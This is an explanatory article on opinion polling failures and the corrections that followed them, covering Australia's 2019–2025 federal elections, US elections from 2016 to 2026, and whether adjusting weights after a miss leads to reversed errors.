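Australians rank the candidates for the House of Representatives in order. The Parliament of Australia's *2025 Australian Federal Election* explains that the electoral commission distributes all preferences between Labor and the Coalition, the conservative alliance of the Liberal and National parties, after every election. A ballot for a small party counts towards whichever of the two the voter ranked higher. As in any two-party race, the error on the margin is double the error in Labor's share.

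To estimate this figure, the two-party-preferred vote, pollsters estimate first preferences and then how votes for smaller parties and independents flow to Labor or the Coalition. In 2025 Labor won 34.6% of first preferences and the Coalition 31.8%. The other 33.6% went to smaller parties and independents, and 61.3% of those votes flowed to Labor, so Labor's two-party share was 34.6 + 0.613 × 33.6 = 55.2%. A poll can be wrong about first preferences, preference flows, or both.

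### The 2019 polls and how close they were to one another

Australian polls had an excellent record before 2019. Newspoll, the best-known poll, had an average error of 0.35 points in its final two-party figures for the four elections from 2007 to 2016. The Conversation's *How can Australia reduce the risk of another systemic polling failure* reports that 25 of the 26 final polls in those years had the right winner.

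The final polls before Australia's 2019 federal election all predicted the wrong winner. On average, they put Labor at about 51.4% of the two-party-preferred vote, but it won 48.5%. They overstated Labor's first-preference vote by about 2 points and understated the Coalition's by about 3.

The 16 polls that four companies published during the campaign were also remarkably alike, with all of them putting the Coalition at 48%, 48.5% or 49%. Mark the Ballot's *My initial approach to testing for under-dispersion* (2019), a post on a polling blog, calculates how unlikely that was. The Coalition averaged 48.6% and the average sample was about 1,400 people, so sampling error alone should produce a standard deviation of √(0.486 × 0.514 / 1,400), or 1.3 points. The 16 published figures had a standard deviation of less than 0.5.

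The blog calculated how often a random sample of each poll's size would round to a figure in that narrow range if the true share were 48.6%. The chance was about 40% for the smallest poll, with 707 respondents, and almost 60% for the largest, with 3,008. Multiplying all 16 chances gives a probability of 1 in 49,706. The blog chose the range after seeing the results, which makes the agreement look somewhat less likely than it was, but a separate test of the overall spread gave 1 in 108,282. Weighting usually adds noise, so real polls should have differed even more than random samples would.

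The narrow spread may have causes other than companies copying one another. Online polls often question the same panel members repeatedly, so their samples are not independent. Bonham suggests that a company might also have smoothed its own results, and notes that Newspoll had once published the same two-party figure six times in a row. But there is some direct evidence of herding. Goot reports in *The polls* that one pollster said after the election that he had withheld his figures because they were at odds with everyone else's.

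### The 2020 inquiry

The market research industry's association and the Statistical Society of Australia set up a joint inquiry, chaired by the survey researcher Darren Pennay, which reported in November 2020. It obtained no raw data from the polling companies, whereas the British inquiry of 2015 had obtained raw data from every firm. Roy Morgan refused to cooperate (Thomas 2020, *Inquiry into the Performance of the Opinion Polls*), and the other three companies gave only limited help.

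The panel therefore relied on published information and on surveys taken after the election. In one of these, 54% of people with a tertiary education said they had voted for Labor or the Greens, and 33% for the Coalition. Among people with no qualifications beyond school, the figures were 40% and 48%. Pollsters typically weighted by age, sex and location but not by education. The panel concluded that the polls had almost certainly included too many graduates, had most likely included too many politically engaged people, and had not corrected for either.

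The panel found no compelling evidence that Coalition voters had hidden their views or that there had been a large late swing. Nicholas Biddle of the Australian National University, who interviewed the same voters before and after the election, disagreed about the swing. According to Inside Story, he concluded that undecided voters and people who had intended to back smaller parties decided the result by moving to the Coalition. In Bonham's early figures, votes cast before election day had moved further towards the Coalition than votes cast on the day, which is evidence against a late swing. The mix of early voters had changed, though, so the comparison is not conclusive.

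The panel said it could not rule out herding. The polls might also have converged because they used similar methods with similar weaknesses, and without the data the panel could not tell how much each factor had contributed.

The inquiry made ten recommendations. It asked pollsters to find better ways to weight their samples, and considered education the most promising variable and past vote worth trying. It also called for an enforceable code of conduct, fuller disclosure of methods, better measures of uncertainty, and routine reporting of how many respondents were undecided.

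### Testing the new weights on 2019 data

Australian National University researchers released a survey from April 2019 that overstated Labor about as much as the commercial polls did. *The impact of weighting by educational attainment and past vote* (Pennay, Misson and Neiger, 2021) used this survey to test the proposed corrections. The 1,684 respondents analysed belonged to a randomly recruited panel. Panel members had reported their 2016 vote soon after that election, and the panel's managers asked them about it again in June 2019.

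| Weighting | Overstatement of Labor's two-party share (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Age, sex and location | 5.2 |
| Age, sex, location and education | 4.1 |
| The same, plus past vote recalled three years later | 4.5 |
| The same, plus past vote reported soon after the election | 2.4 |
| Only past vote reported soon after the election | 0.6 |

Weighting by education removed about a point of the error, although the gain was not statistically significant. Weighting by past vote helped much more, but only when people had reported their vote soon after casting it. Three years later, 14% of those who had first reported voting Labor in 2016 said they had voted for the Coalition. The Coalition's recalled share rose to 47%, compared with an actual 42%, and weighting it back to 42% removed some genuine Coalition support.

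The test probably exaggerates the memory problem, because the later question came just after people had voted in 2019. It also shows how much the results depend on the sample, since the unweighted data did better than most of the weighted versions, which no pollster could have known in advance.

### What pollsters changed

Nine firms founded the Australian Polling Council, which published its code in June 2021. The council's *Code of Conduct* (2021) requires members to publish a short statement giving the client, dates, method and sample size, and a longer one listing the weighting variables and their sources. Members must also disclose how they calculated the two-party figure and how many respondents were undecided. The code forbids manipulating results to resemble other published research.

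One figure that members must disclose is the effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. YouGov's *Short Methodology Statement* (2025) reports 1,509 respondents but an effective sample of 848, which raises the margin of error from 2.5 points to 3.4. The code does not require members to release respondents' answers, which the inquiry had most needed, and it does not bind firms outside the council.

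Pollsters also changed how they weighted their samples. Of the eight firms whose weighting variables Goot could establish for 2025, seven used education and seven used how respondents recalled voting at the previous election. Newspoll had combined telephone and online interviews but was entirely online by 2025. Nearly all the other polls relied wholly or partly on online panels, which left few polls that could reveal any bias the panels shared.

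### An accurate average in 2022 and a reversal in 2025

| Election | Labor's two-party share in final polls | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51.4% | 48.5% | 2.9 too high |
| 2022 | about 52% | 52.1% | close to zero |
| 2025 | 52.3% | 55.2% | 2.9 too low |

The 2022 average was accurate partly by luck. Bonham (2022), in *Federal Election 2022*, found that four of the five final polls overstated Labor's first-preference vote, Newspoll by 3.4 points. All five also underestimated the share of other voters' preferences that would reach Labor, and the errors cancelled. The polls had overstated Labor's first-preference vote in 2019 as well.

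In 2025 all ten final polls understated Labor's two-party share. On average they had Labor's first-preference vote 2.7 points too low and the Coalition's 2.4 points too high. *2025 Federal Election Pollster Performance Review* (Bonham 2025) attributes 2.5 points of the two-party error to errors in the major parties' first preferences and only 0.1 points to preference flows.

The polls' typical error in the gap between the parties' first-preference votes was 4.8 points. This was large by Australian standards, but Goot considers it roughly in line with the international record compiled by Jennings and Wlezien.

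The table gives each firm's final estimate, with the weights it disclosed.

| Firm | Education weight | Past-vote weight | Labor's two-party share | Points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | No | Yes | 53% | 2.2 |
| RedBridge/Accent | Yes | No | 53% | 2.2 |
| Spectre | Yes | Yes | 53% | 2.2 |
| Resolve | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 53% | 2.2 |
| Newspoll | Yes | Yes | 52.5% | 2.7 |
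| YouGov | Yes | Yes | 52.2% | 3.0 |
| Essential | Yes | Yes | 52.1% | 3.1 |
| DemosAU | Yes | Yes | 52% | 3.2 |
| Freshwater | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 51.5% | 3.7 |
| Ipsos | Yes | Yes | 51% | 4.2 |

The six firms that used both weights missed by 3.1 points on average, and the two that left one out missed by 2.2. With so few polls, chance could easily produce that gap. Even if the gap is real, the new weights would explain less than a third of the six firms' average error.

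Past-vote weighting might still have kept the polls too close to the 2022 result, since their average was 0.2 points from it. Bonham warns of this risk for firms that collect recalled votes continuously. But the polls still moved despite the weighting, from around 48% for Labor at the start of 2025. RedBridge/Accent, which did not weight by past vote, also put Labor well below its actual result.

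### Deliberate caution or ordinary error

Ipsos's research director said the company had "overcorrected" after some earlier polls leaned slightly too far to the left. Its final poll was the least accurate.

Freshwater's chief executive, Michael Turner, blamed a late swing, but the timing of the polls does not support this. Polls that finished three to six days before the election had Labor at 52.6% on average, and those that finished one or two days before had it at 52%. Election-day votes did swing further to Labor than early votes, but Bonham estimates that even if late swing caused all of that difference, it would account for just under half a point of the error.

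Turner also said that Freshwater had overestimated how many Labor supporters would defect after voting No in the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice. Freshwater had weighted its data by recalled referendum vote, but so had YouGov and Spectre, which came closer to the result. The weighting alone therefore does not explain Freshwater's larger error. Without Freshwater and Ipsos, the average for Labor rises only to 52.6%, still 2.6 points too low.

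Other firms may have been cautious without admitting it. Roy Morgan had Labor at 55.5% in mid-April, almost exactly the eventual result, but at 53% in its final poll. Bonham notes that firms with unusually high or low figures for Labor moved toward the middle at the end. Pollsters had overstated Labor's first-preference vote at the two previous elections, and few people expected a landslide. Political journalists reportedly thought YouGov's seat-by-seat model was absurdly high when it gave Labor 84 seats, but Labor won 94. Goot thinks a shared assumption that Labor could not win by much is a more likely explanation for the convergence than copying.

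The spread of the final polls is weaker evidence of herding than it was in 2019. Their standard deviation was 0.7 points, which Bonham calls extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But applying the blog's test of the overall spread to the ten polls and their sample sizes gives random sampling about a one in thirteen chance of producing a spread this narrow. Demographic weighting adds noise, and weighting by past vote removes some of it. In Pennay and colleagues' data, using both left the variance between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of a simple random sample, so the one in thirteen estimate is reasonable for most of these firms. AAPOR's inquiry into the 2024 US polls found no herding behind their narrow spread.

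Caution therefore probably explains Ipsos's extra error and perhaps part of the others', but most of the miss looks like ordinary shared error. The reversal is weak evidence of overcorrection, since chance alone would reverse the direction of the error about half the time.

Outsiders cannot test these explanations by reweighting the interviews, as the British inquiry did in 2016. Only four of the ten firms belonged to the Australian Polling Council, and Freshwater and Resolve did not disclose their weighting variables. Goot notes that every poll had picked the right winner, so nobody called for a new inquiry.

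## The United States from 2016 to 2026: weighting by education and past vote

American pollsters have had more chances than Australian ones to test their corrections. Many began weighting by education after Donald Trump's unexpected win in 2016, and many added party affiliation or past vote after 2020. The polls still understated support for Trump in 2020 and 2024, and then for the Democrats in the 2026 midterms.

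The table shows the average signed error on the margin across all offices. The figures up to 2024 come from Pasek and colleagues, who carried out AAPOR's inquiry into that year's polls. The 2026 figure comes from Morris, who compared polling averages with results race by race, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Election | Trump on the ballot | Signed error on the margin |
|---|---|---|
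| 2016 | Yes | 3.1 too Democratic |
| 2018 | No | 0.1 too Democratic |
| 2020 | Yes | 4.6 too Democratic |
| 2022 | No | 0.6 too Republican |
| 2024 | Yes | 2.7 too Democratic |
| 2026 | No | 3.5 too Republican |

The polls clearly overestimated support for the Democrats only when Trump was running. Each round of changes therefore had its first national test in a midterm, when Trump, whose supporters the polls had missed, was not on the ballot.

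### 2016: state polls that ignored education

AAPOR set up a committee on election polling in the spring of 2016, months before that year's polling failure. The committee's *2016 Election Polling Report* counted the year's national polls among the most accurate since 1936. Those polls had Hillary Clinton about 3 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by 2. The state polls, which matter more because states decide the presidency, were much less accurate. Pasek and colleagues later put the average absolute error on the margin at 5.7 points for state polls and 2.1 for national polls.

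The committee found that some Trump voters did not tell pollsters their choice until after the election, and that many state polls had not weighted by education. College graduates are more likely than others to answer surveys, and in 2016 education divided the parties' voters more sharply than before.

Suppose that 40% of a state's voters have degrees, but 55% of a poll's respondents do. If the Democrat wins 55% of graduates and 44% of everyone else, the Democrat's true share is 0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 44% = 48.4%. The poll gives 0.55 × 55% + 0.45 × 44% = 50.05%, which overstates the Democrat's margin by 3.3 points. If 50% of graduates and 51% of everyone else had backed the Democrat, the same sample would have missed the margin by only 0.3 points. A pollster could therefore ignore education with little harm as long as the two groups voted almost alike.

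The University of New Hampshire's poll did not originally weight by education in 2016. Its director, Andrew Smith, wrote that the poll had consistently been the most accurate in the state without the weight, according to Literary Hub's *How pollsters got the 2016 election so wrong*. Clinton won New Hampshire by 0.4 points, and the poll matched the result only after Smith added the weight. He already knew the result by then, as ComRes and Opinium did when they reworked their 2015 polls, so the match is weak evidence that the weight would prevent the next error.

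Education explains only part of the 2016 polling error. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, had weighted by education throughout his career. Marquette's last poll of 2016 still showed Clinton 6 points ahead in Wisconsin, which Trump won by less than 1 point.

### 2020: a larger miss with education weights in place

More pollsters weighted by education after 2016. The political scientists Anthony Rentsch and Brian Schaffner had recorded which weights pollsters used that year, and Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* did the same for 2024 and found that weighting by education and past vote had become more common. The change seemed to have worked in the 2018 midterms, when the average signed error was close to zero. But in 2020 the polls overstated the Democrats by more than they had in 2016.

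Pasek and colleagues' figures for presidential polls alone show how the problem moved. A minus sign means that the polls overstated the Republican.

| Year | Signed error: national polls | Signed error: state polls | Absolute error: national polls | Absolute error: state polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.0 | −1.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | +3.3 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | +4.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
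| 2024 | +2.5 | +2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The state polls' absolute error fell in 2020, as expected if education weights had helped, but their lean towards the Democrats grew. The national polls, which had been good in 2016, became about as biased as the state polls. The national polls were also slightly less accurate in 2024 than in 2016, the year people remember as the failure.

AAPOR's second inquiry, the *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling Report*, found that polls for senator and governor overstated the Democrats' margin by 6.0 points on average, and that the error in a state's Senate race was often larger than the error in its presidential race. This makes it unlikely that the polls missed simply because people were embarrassed to admit supporting Trump, since they had less reason to hide a vote for a Republican senator. No interviewing method was clearly more accurate than the others.

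The 2020 inquiry could not identify the cause, and the earlier example shows why. Suppose the poll now has the right proportion of graduates, but among people without degrees, 10% of Democrats and only 9% of Republicans answer. The Democrat then has 46.6% of the non-graduates who respond, instead of the true 44%, and 50.0% in the poll overall. The error on the margin is 3.1 points, almost as large as when the pollster ignored education. Weighting by education, age or race cannot remove an error that arises within each group, and a researcher with only the polls and the census cannot detect it.

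Low response rates make such gaps more likely. *All polls are models now* (2026), an article in Morris's newsletter Strength In Numbers, reports that the response rate for Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, and that the most rigorous surveys now get between 1.6% and 3.4%. A half-point gap between the two parties' response rates hardly matters at 36%, but at 2% it gives one party a third more respondents than it should have relative to the other.

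Pollsters needed to weight by a direct measure of political leaning, and party affiliation and past vote were the obvious choices. Kennedy reports that by 2024 almost 70% of national polls used at least one of them.

### Past-vote weighting before and during 2024

Nate Cohn, who oversees the New York Times/Siena poll, argued before the 2024 election that weighting by recalled vote predictably overstates support for the party that lost the last election. More people claim to have voted for the winner than really did, so weighting their answers to match the true result gives the losing party's voters too much weight. In a blog post, *A question for Nate Cohn at the New York Times*, the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned whether this is always true, and Cohn replied below the post with cases from earlier elections.

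Weighting by past vote would have made polls less accurate in 2004 but improved a Wisconsin poll in 2020. In 2004, respondents recalled having preferred George W. Bush to Al Gore by 7 points in 2000, although Gore had narrowly won the popular vote. Weighting to the true 2000 result would have put John Kerry ahead of Bush, who went on to win. In 2020, an ABC/Washington Post poll had Joe Biden 17 points ahead in Wisconsin, which he won by less than 1 point. Past-vote weighting would have cut his lead in the poll to 12 points, removing about 5 points of a 16-point error.

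A reader added Cohn's figures for six Times/Siena state polls from the 2024 campaign, calculated with and without past-vote weights. The table compares them with the election results.

| State | Without past-vote weights | With past-vote weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Harris +4 | Trump +1 | Trump +1.7 |
| Michigan | Harris +1 | Trump +1 | Trump +1.4 |
| Wisconsin | Harris +2 | Trump +1 | Trump +0.9 |
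| North Carolina | Trump +3 | Trump +6 | Trump +3.2 |
| Arizona | Trump +5 | Trump +3 | Trump +5.5 |
| Georgia | Trump +4 | Trump +6 | Trump +2.2 |

The weights would have made the three northern polls almost exact and the other three worse. The average absolute error would have fallen slightly, from 2.3 points to 1.7, and the average signed error would have gone from 1.7 points too Democratic to 0.5 too Republican. The interviews took place weeks before the vote, so some of the error may reflect later changes of opinion, but both sets of estimates use the same interviews.

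Weighting by past vote also changed the overall picture of the race. Cohn described two "parallel universes" of polling in an article excerpted in Political Wire's *Polling decision leads to two distinct stories of election* (2024). Polls without past-vote weights had Harris narrowly ahead nationally and holding an edge in the northern battlegrounds. Polls with them had Harris clearly ahead nationally and the battlegrounds very tight, nearly a repeat of 2020. Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points and the three northern battlegrounds by 1 to 2. The polls without past-vote weights were therefore closer to the national result, while those with them were closer in the states that decided the election.

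Cohn thought the weighted polls resembled the 2020 result because of which pollsters chose the method. Those whose samples contained too many Democrats had the most reason to weight by past vote, since it made their results plausible again. Many of them also relied on online panels full of politically engaged people, who seldom switch parties. If everyone in a sample voted last time and nobody has changed sides, weighting by past vote will reproduce the last election's result even if the rest of the electorate has shifted.

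Other weighting choices could matter as much. According to a comment on Gelman's post, the political scientist Josh Clinton reweighted a single poll in several defensible ways and got Democratic leads ranging from 1 to 9 points.

### What the 2024 inquiry found

Pasek and colleagues collected 611 poll results from 86 firms, covering 95 contests in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. The average absolute error on the margin was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. State presidential polls had their smallest error since 1944.

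A small part of the improvement in 2024 came from pollsters concentrating on swing states. They conducted 190 of the 291 state presidential polls in seven swing states, where the average error was 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 in other states. Fifteen states had no published presidential poll during those two weeks, whereas every state had at least one in 2016 and 2020. If the polls had been split evenly between swing states and the rest, the 2024 average error would have been 3.3 points instead of 3.0, still well below the 4.8 points of 2020.

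Most of the error that remained was shared, since the average lean towards the Democrats was 2.7 points.

Almost no method was clearly linked to accuracy. Sampling from voter files did no better than sampling from opt-in panels, and how pollsters contacted people made little difference. Polls that weighted by party identification were slightly more accurate, but firms that did so also tended to do other things differently. Republican-affiliated firms did slightly better than others in 2024, but not in 2022, when the polls had no overall Democratic lean. Strength In Numbers noted that the most accurate pollsters of 2024 had been among the worst in 2018 and 2022. A firm whose results always lean Republican will look skilled whenever other polls lean Democratic.

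The choice of likely-voter model had the strongest association with polling error. Firms that estimated turnout from voting records, or from several characteristics at once, had smaller errors than firms that relied on whether respondents said they would vote. Firms that gave each respondent a probability of voting did better than firms that sorted respondents into voters and non-voters. This evidence came from the 39 firms that filled in a questionnaire.

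Twenty-four pollsters also handed over respondents' answers, which allowed a more direct test. Pasek and colleagues took 48 samples that recorded how people had voted in 2020 and weighted them in different ways:

| Weighting | Overstatement of the Democratic margin (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9 |
| Demographics only | 5.1 |
| The firm's own weights | 4.3 |
| Demographics and 2020 vote | 3.4 |

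The last row leaves out up to three samples for which the pollsters supplied no weights. Adding past vote removed about a third of the error left after demographic weighting, but the samples still leaned towards the Democrats. Pollsters volunteered these polls, which were less accurate than the full set of 611, so the size of the gain may not apply to polling in general.

The same study explains why the lean remained. Most polls assumed that the 2024 electorate would look like that of 2020, but turnout held up better in counties that had backed Trump than in those that had backed Biden. Polls also included too few people who voted in 2024 but not in 2020, a group that leaned Republican. Republicans in strongly Republican counties were harder to reach than their Democratic neighbours, and most polls overstated Harris's lead among Hispanic voters. Pasek and colleagues attribute a moderate share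 of the remaining lean to turnout.

They also tested whether firms had copied one another. Polls within each swing state varied by 2.3 points on the margin, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. If firms had been adjusting their figures to match published polls, each new poll should have been closer to polls from the previous seven days than to those from the following seven. Only one firm's polls showed that pattern.

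### Preparing for the same error again

Many people took the polls' underestimates of Trump's support in 2016, 2020 and 2024 as evidence of a lasting problem with measuring Republican voters. Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support again* concluded that current methods were badly suited to measuring Trump's voters. It allowed that the effect might disappear when he left politics but called it safer to assume that hard-to-detect Republicans would remain. Pew Research Center began weighting by past presidential vote as well as party. In explaining the change, Pew cited the three underestimates among its reasons, but it expected little extra effect with party already in the weights.

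The Times/Siena poll also moved towards weighting by recalled vote, which its director had criticised in 2024. According to the blog post *Survey Statistics*, the poll began weighting by a "synthetic 2024 vote". The pollsters check respondents' recalled votes against official records of who voted and fill in missing answers with estimates. They also added a score that combines many characteristics to predict how each person voted in 2024. These changes deal with faulty memory, but the pollsters are still weighting their sample to match the last election.

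State elections in 2025 gave an early sign that the error might go the other way. In New Jersey, the Democrat Mikie Sherrill won the governorship by about 14 points after most final polls had shown a single-digit lead. Nuttycombe and Foley examine past-vote weighting in polls of Virginia's election for governor, held the same day. On average, respondents in polls that asked about 2024 vote matched the state's 2024 result. But people who turned out in 2025 had backed Harris by 11.7 points, according to exit polls, about 6 points more than the state as a whole.

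Nuttycombe and Foley's organisation, State Navigate, weighted its Virginia polls by party identification instead. Its respondents' recalled vote came within 0.3 points of the exit poll, and State Navigate says it was the most accurate pollster of 2025. Its polls still slightly understated the Democrats' support, because they gave the Republican 96.4% of Trump's voters when the true figure was nearer 93%.

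In October 2026 Nuttycombe and Foley warned that national polls had the same problem. About half of the polls they collected reported recalled vote, and the samples in those polls were on average only 2.2 points more favourable to Harris than the 2024 result. They thought that gap was too small for a midterm under an unpopular Republican president. Morris had given a similar warning in September. Most voters who followed the polls worried about the opposite error. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes Marc Novicoff of The Atlantic, who described Democrats who remembered 2016 and 2024 and braced for disappointment.

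### The 2026 miss

Polls from the last three weeks of the 2026 campaign had the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote. On November 13, with counting almost complete, Morris projected that they would win it by about 14. Kellner (2026), a former president of YouGov, gives nearly the same figures in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* and calls the polling miss the largest national error at any presidential or midterm election this century. Forecasters typically gave the Democrats about 235 House seats, and they were on course for about 260.

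Across all races, the miss was smaller. Democrats beat the polling averages by 3.5 points on average in the races Morris examined, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. The error was the fourth largest in that series, after 2020, 1998 and 2016. It was similar across Senate, House and governor's races, at 3.2 or 3.3 points. In *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, Morris and Nir (2026) reject some commentators' claim that this was the worst general election for polls on record.

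Some very large errors in Senate races are hidden in the averages. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 contests, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. The Democrat Roy Cooper won North Carolina by 19.5 points. His most favourable late poll, from AtlasIntel, had him 15 points ahead the day before the election. Garcia (2026), in *The tortured pollsters department*, recalls discounting that poll because of the firm's uneven record.

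Keeter compared three polling averages with unofficial results in 27 Senate and governor's races and in the House vote as a whole. The polls correctly indicated that the Democrats would probably take the House and had more than enough chances to win a Senate majority. Morris calls 2026 the first year since 2012 in which polls understated the Democrats overall. In Pasek and colleagues' database, however, polls understated them by 0.6 points in 2022, though an error that small can change sign depending on which polls are included.

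### Who was missing from the 2026 polls

Morris considered two main explanations for the miss. Either Democrats had become less willing than Republicans to answer surveys, or pollsters had reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. To test these explanations, Morris compared polls that Strength In Numbers ran with the survey firm Verasight against The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted.

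If too few Democrats had answered, the sample should have been too Republican. But the respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris in 2024 by almost the same margin as actual voters had, and they favoured the Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Morris also checked whether the polls had found the right number of people who were changing sides:

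| 2024 vote | Strength In Numbers, "definitely" voting (Democrat–Republican) | The Voter Poll (Democrat–Republican) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9–89 | 7–91 |
| Harris | 97–2 | 97–2 |
| Did not vote | 70–22 | 71–25 |

The two surveys agree closely, so non-response does not seem to explain the error in this poll. Morris concluded that turnout models caused most of the miss, and that the models that relied most on voting history had the largest errors. These models give people who missed earlier elections a low probability of voting. Morris and Nir point out that new and infrequent voters voted heavily for the Democrats in 2026.

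The test has several limits. It uses data from one organisation, and Morris, who runs it, defends past-vote weighting. The test alone cannot catch every kind of non-response, because Trump voters who switched to the Democrats might have been less likely to take surveys. The table is evidence against that, but The Voter Poll is also a survey and could have missed the same people. Both surveys depend on people recalling their 2024 vote correctly. The success of the "definitely" group does not show that pollsters should always trust what people say about voting, since that rule did worse in 2024 than models based on voting records. The final Strength In Numbers poll had the Democrats 12 points ahead, which understated their lead by 2 points.

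Keeter's account also makes Democratic non-response a less likely explanation for polls understating Democratic support. Democratic supporters were more engaged throughout the campaign and more likely than Republicans to take pre-election surveys. Raw samples would have contained too many Democrats, so any understatement would have had to come from the weights or the turnout models.

Kellner blames the samples instead. Polls that published an age breakdown had the Democrats about 20 points ahead among people under 30, but a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters put the Democratic lead in that group at 41. The polls also had the Democrats ahead by about 65 points among black voters and 20 among Asian voters, compared with 80 and 30 in the Times analysis. Kellner estimates that young voters account for half of the 5-point national error and minority voters for about 2 points.

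The arithmetic works if people under 30 were about 12% of voters, because a 21-point error in a group of that size adds 2.5 points to the total error. But some voters are both young and black, so the two estimates overlap. Subgroup figures are also unreliable evidence about the total, because errors in one group can cancel errors in another. In 2024, Pasek and colleagues found that polling firms agreeing on the national result differed by 15 to 20 points on groups such as young adults.

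Kellner's explanation and Morris's may partly describe the same people. A model based on voting history would remove young voters who skipped 2024, and the young respondents who remained would look more Republican than the young people who voted. The samples could also have been at fault. Dimock notes that bogus respondents in opt-in polls distort estimates, especially for young and Hispanic adults. AtlasIntel, which recruits people online at random instead of using a panel, came close to the Times figure for under-30s, but Kellner says it shared the other polls' error on minority voters.

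A late swing is a weaker explanation. Morris accepts that late events and undecided voters can produce errors of a couple of points, but thinks misses of 5 to 10 points in many states at once suggest a systematic error. In the Strength In Numbers polls, people who were certain to vote already favoured the Democrats by 15 points in September and October, so the final margin can be explained without voters switching sides late.

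### How much the correction contributed

Past-vote weights and turnout models can both produce an estimated electorate that looks too much like the last one. The Voter Poll's figures allow a rough estimate of how much that would matter. Suppose that 10% of 2026 voters had not voted in 2024, that everyone else had backed Harris or Trump, and that each group split its House vote as The Voter Poll recorded.

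| How the 2024 voters in the electorate had voted | Share who skipped 2024 | Democratic lead in the House vote |
|---|---|---|
| Harris by 5 points | 10% | 13.6 |
| Harris by 0.7 | 10% | 10.1 |
| Harris by 0.7 | 5% | 8.1 |
| Trump by 1.5 (the 2024 result) | 10% | 8.3 |

The first row uses the electorate that turned out and gives nearly the actual result, so the assumed 10% is reasonable. The second uses the average sample that Nuttycombe and Foley found in October, and its lead is 3.5 points lower even though voters' preferences are the same. The third halves the number of new voters, which lowers the lead by another 2 points. The polls' average lead of about 9 points falls between the second and third rows. The match is only approximate, because Nuttycombe and Foley's samples included state polls and half of the polls did not publish the figure. It still suggests that the polls' main error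 was in the make-up of the electorate and that they measured opinion within each group fairly well.

Whether past-vote weighting caused that error depends on the stage at which pollsters applied it. A firm that weighted its likely voters to the 2024 result in effect assumed that Trump's winning coalition would turn out again, but many of his voters skipped the midterm. That assumption would produce the whole error, as the last row shows. A firm that weighted all adults to the 2024 result and then estimated who would vote allowed for a change in the electorate. Strength In Numbers did this, and its result among respondents certain to vote was almost right. Morris and Nir still defend past-vote weighting.

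Misreported votes add a smaller error even when a firm weights all adults, because some of Trump's 2024 voters no longer say they backed him. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated this error at 1 to 2 points in the Republicans' favour. They made the estimate before the result, which makes it more convincing than an explanation fitted to the miss afterwards. It would account for between a fifth and two fifths of the national error of about 5 points.

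Turnout models probably account for more. Pollsters had used them before 2026 and had not introduced them to find missing Trump voters. But the evidence from 2024 favoured models that used voting records over those that used people's own statements, and a firm that followed that evidence would have moved towards the kind of model that did worst in 2026. Pasek and colleagues had described midterm electorates as more predictable than presidential ones because fewer occasional voters vote in midterms. Dimock thought midterm turnout was harder to predict, and the 2026 election supports Dimock's view.

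In both 2024 and 2026, most polls underrepresented voters who had skipped the previous election. These voters leaned against the president's party each time, favouring the Republicans in 2024 and the Democrats by 46 points in 2026. Weights and models built on the previous election would therefore understate support for the opposition in both years, which would explain why the error reversed even if pollsters had not overreacted. Two elections are too few to establish this as a rule.

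The 2026 miss was therefore partly a result of the correction. Weighting by recalled vote probably added a point or two to the average poll's error, and more at firms that used it to set the make-up of their likely voters. Dropping the weights might not have helped, because Democrats were more willing to answer and unweighted samples might have overstated their support. Researchers could settle this by repeating the 2024 experiment on the 2026 interviews, with and without past-vote weights and with and without each firm's turnout model.

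## Would correcting for the last miss have helped? The polling cases compared

In three of the five national cases, the polls missed in the opposite direction at the next election. In the other two, the error almost disappeared and then came back. The table gives the error in the margin between the two main parties, except for France, where it gives the error in the far-right candidate's share. The figures for 1948 to 1956 are Gallup's.

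| Miss | Main changes | Next election | The election after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 1948: 9.4 too Republican | Better samples, later interviews, most undecided voters assigned to the Democrat | 1952: 8.7 too Democratic | 1956: 3.6 too Republican |
| France 2002: 3 to 6 too low | Few | 2007: 3 to 6 too high | 2012: 1 to 4 too low |
| Britain 2015: 6.5 towards Labour | Better samples, new turnout models | 2017: 5.4 towards Conservatives | 2019: 1.9 towards Labour |
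| US 2016: 3.1 too Democratic | Weighting by education | 2018: 0.1 too Democratic | 2020: 4.6 too Democratic |
| Australia 2019: 5.8 towards Labor | Weighting by education and past vote | 2022: close to zero | 2025: 5.8 towards the Coalition |

At the next election, the error improved in two cases, reversed in three and stayed the same in none. At the election after that, the error was smaller than the original miss in three cases, larger and in the same direction in the United States, and equally large but in the opposite direction in Australia.

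Three other misses in Britain and the United States can also be compared with a later election. The polling error roughly halved after the British miss of 1992, nearly vanished after the American miss of 2020, and reversed after the American miss of 2024. With these included, the total is four improvements and four reversals.

Five cases are too few to show whether corrections cause reversals. If each new error were equally likely to go either way, three or more of the five would reverse half the time. Three out of five is compatible with a true reversal rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. In France, the error reversed in 2007 even though pollsters had left their techniques largely unchanged, which counts against overcorrection as the general explanation.

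### Large errors usually shrink on their own

Polls usually improve after their worst years even if pollsters change nothing, because the bad luck behind an unusually large error rarely repeats in full. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

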